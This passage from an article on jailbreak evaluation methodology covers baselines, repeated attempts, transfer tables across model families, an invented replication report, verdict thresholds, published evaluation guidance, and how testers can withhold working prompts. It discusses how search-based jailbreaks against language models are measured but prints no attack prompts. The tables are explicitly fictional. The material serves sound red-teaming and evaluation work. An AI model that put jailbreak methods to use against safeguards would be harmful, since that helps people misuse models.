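Every target model needs its own baseline, measured with unmodified requests. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, the baselines scored by the model judge were 24% for Vicuna and zero for Llama 2 and Qwen3, an average of 8%. Subtracting this average from all three results would overstate an attack's gain on Vicuna by 16 percentage points and understate it on the other two by 8.

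The baseline should also allow as many attempts as the attack. For an attack that gets five answers per request, Nguyen and colleagues recommend asking the unchanged question both once and five times. Comparing the attack with the five-answer baseline shows what the altered prompt adds beyond repetition. They also recommend keeping the result for each request, because a gain of 20 points could mean 20 new successes in 100 requests, or 30 new successes and 10 requests that succeeded at baseline but failed under the attack.

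A report should list every target the tester tried, including those on which the attack failed. Otherwise, readers can't distinguish two successes on two targets from two successes on six. The report should also list abandoned targets and give the reason for each, such as a blocked account or a model the provider withdrew partway through testing. These reasons may be innocent, but a tester may also give up sooner on a target where the attack is doing badly.

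In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues criticise a similar gap in the system cards of large AI developers. The developers disclose very little about why they chose the benchmarks they report or whether they ran others and left them out.

### Transfer tests by source and target

For transfer tests, a table with one row per source model and one column per target model shows the direction of transfer for each result. In this invented example, models P, Q and R come from three different families, and each figure is the number of successful attacks out of 100 requests. Brackets mark tests on the source model itself.

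| Prompts found on | Target P | Target Q | Target R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (60) | 12 | 35 |
| Q | 41 | (55) | Not run: model withdrawn |
| R | 8 | 5 | (9) |
| No attack | 2 | 12 | 3 |

Prompts from P did no better on Q than the plain requests, but prompts from Q did 39 points better than the plain requests on P. Prompts from R hardly worked on R, so their failure elsewhere is weak evidence about transfer. Reporting only the average over the five transfer tests, about 20%, would hide these results.

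### An invented report

The following report is fictional. A tester rebuilds a search-based attack that its inventors developed on family A and wants to know whether the prompts also work on family B.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of test | Reproduction on A, then a transfer test of the same prompts on B |
| Targets | One open-weight chat model per family, with commits recorded, at 16 bits |
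| Access | Run locally, 3 to 5 August 2026 |
| Text handling | Each developer's tokenizer and chat template, no system prompt |
| Filters | None |
| Settings | Temperature 0, at most 512 tokens, no separate reasoning |
| Requests and attempts | 100 requests from a public list, one final prompt and one response each, no retries |
| Judge | One fixed version of a model judge. People also checked the 200 responses to attacks: 2 false successes and 3 missed ones in A, 1 and 2 in B |
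| Fixed in advance | Targets, requests, judge and criterion: an ASR at least 20 points above baseline |
| Baseline | 2 of 100 in each family |
| Result in A | 48 of 100 (95% interval 38 to 58) |
| Result in B | 9 of 100 (95% interval 5 to 16) |
| Abandoned targets | A second model from B, dropped before scoring because its chat template was faulty |
| Ties | None to either developer or to the attack's inventors |
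| Verdict | The attack met the criterion in A and did not replicate in B |

The success in A mainly shows that the rebuilt attack works, so a broken rebuild probably didn't cause the failure in B. Using the human verdicts would change the counts to 49 and 10 but not the conclusion. The report doesn't show whether a new search on B would succeed, because the tester only sent prompts found on A.

Pooling the two families would give 57 successes in 200, or 28.5%. That is 26.5 points above the baseline, so the average exceeds the 20-point threshold even though B falls far short of it. Adding a second model from A would raise the average further without making the attack work better on B.

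An average can also change depending on which rows it includes. The model judge's mean ASR across the eight attacks and three models that Nguyen and colleagues tested was 26.8%, but including the plain requests lowers it to 24.7%. An average is therefore useful only if the report also gives the result for each family and states what the average covers.

### Choosing the verdict

"At least 20 points above baseline" can refer to the measured gain or, more strictly, to its whole 95% interval. The tester should decide which before the test. In the invented report, the gain in A is 46 points, with an interval of about 35 to 56 (by Newcombe's method for the difference between two proportions). In B it is 7 points, with an interval of about 0 to 14, so both verdicts hold on either reading.

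With the interval, the four possible verdicts are:

| Verdict | One new family | Several new families |
|---|---|---|
| Replicated | The whole interval is at or above the threshold | The attack replicated in every family |
| Partly replicated | Not used | It replicated in at least one family and did not in at least one other |
| Not replicated | The whole interval is below the threshold | It did not replicate in any family |
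| Inconclusive | The interval includes the threshold, or the test had a serious fault | Any other combination |

A "new" family is one that nobody used to develop the attack. A report that covers several families should give the verdict for each one alongside the overall verdict. If the gain in a single family was 12 points and the criterion was 20, the report should not call the result "partly replicated", because that would present a missed threshold as a partial success.

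Small tests will often be inconclusive under this rule. With 100 requests and a baseline of 2, the attack counts as replicated if it succeeds at least 32 times and as not replicated if it succeeds at most 13 times. Any result from 14 to 31 is inconclusive. More requests would narrow that range, but the tester should choose the number beforehand instead of adding requests until the result looks better.

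A serious fault also makes a result inconclusive. For example, the result in B would have been inconclusive if the rebuilt attack had failed in A too, or if judge errors had been large enough to change the verdict. A baseline above 80% would also have made it inconclusive, because no attack could then add 20 points.

An attack reported as "not replicated" may still have an effect. In B, the gain could be as high as 14 points, which may matter to the developer. The intervals account only for chance in the sample of requests, not for errors by the judge or for how much the prompts would differ if the tester ran the whole search again.

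### Present practice

Existing records rarely contain everything on the list. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JailbreakBench*, a collection of records from the public benchmark of that name, comes closer than most. It lists 2,001 items and includes the target models' final outputs under five attack methods. It also records the main judge's decisions and earlier judges' decisions separately. Another team can therefore apply a new judge to the same outputs, even after a provider has withdrawn the target model.

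However, final outputs don't show how many attempts came before them, so they aren't enough to recalculate the ASR for a smaller number of attempts. The scoring key is also ambiguous, because it uses 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", and "correct" could mean either that the attack worked or that the model resisted it.

Official guidance on evaluations has grown quickly in 2026, but much of it concerns ordinary capability tests. In January, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments on a draft of voluntary practices, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which includes a section on analysing and reporting results. In another document, AI 800-3, NIST used data from 22 language models to argue that more elaborate statistical models can often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

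The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, published guidance called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. It leaves out adversarial testing, including automated tests of refusals, but several of its practices also apply to jailbreaks. Testers should score all models by the same criteria, check automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample, and document each change they make to a test along with its effect on the results.

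The network also says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that whether the prompts should be the same depends on the question. Using the same prompts tests those particular prompts, while adapting them to each model shows what the model can be led to do. In replication, these two approaches correspond roughly to a transfer test and a method re-run.

The guidance that deals most directly with jailbreaks is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED). ISED asks evaluators to state at least the purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. If a model acts as judge, they should also give its version and prompt. This covers much of the list above but leaves out the source model and the kind of repeat test. Readers need both to tell what a second result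 confirms.

Carro and colleagues offer a general protocol for AI evaluations in which the evaluator registers the goals, design and plan before collecting results, then documents and justifies any departure from them. They note that registration tends to reduce false positives in other sciences.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility checklist, which NeurIPS introduced in 2019, includes items such as the number of runs and the variation between them. It predates chat models and model judges, so a jailbreak paper could satisfy it and still leave out the chat template or the judge's errors.

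### When testers withhold the prompts

Publishing working jailbreaks could help people misuse the models. ISED recommends different levels of detail for different audiences. Testers could send jailbreak methods securely to trusted bodies, such as government institutes, and to the developers who have to fix the problem, while the public would get only a description from which nobody could infer the technique. Testers can usually still publish most items on the list above, including the model versions, the judge and the counts.

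Publishing the verdict for each numbered request, without the prompts or answers, lets readers recalculate the ASR, the intervals and the overlap with the baseline, but they can't tell whether the judge was right. An independent group needs to see the answers to check the judge, and needs to run the prompts itself to confirm the result. It could then publish its own counts, judge errors and verdict for each model family.

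The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file before the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file does. Anyone who later receives the file can therefore check that the tester didn't replace the prompts after seeing the results. But the hash doesn't rule out that the tester tried many other prompts beforehand and kept the best. If the file includes some secret random text, outsiders can't confirm guesses at the prompts by hashing them.

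Testing services that keep data private already exist for other purposes. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, NIST launched a programme in July 2026 in which data owners submit test sets and receive leading models' scores on them. Model developers also receive results, but they don't get the data for training. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. A similar service for jailbreaks would also have to control who sees the models' answers, since these may be as dangerous as the prompts.

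With a closed model, the independent group should run its check soon after the original test, ideally on the same dated snapshot, because the developer may block the prompts once it learns of them. The developer may notice them even if nobody tells it, since both tests send the prompts through its servers. Researchers should not wait for the check before reporting a dangerous flaw.
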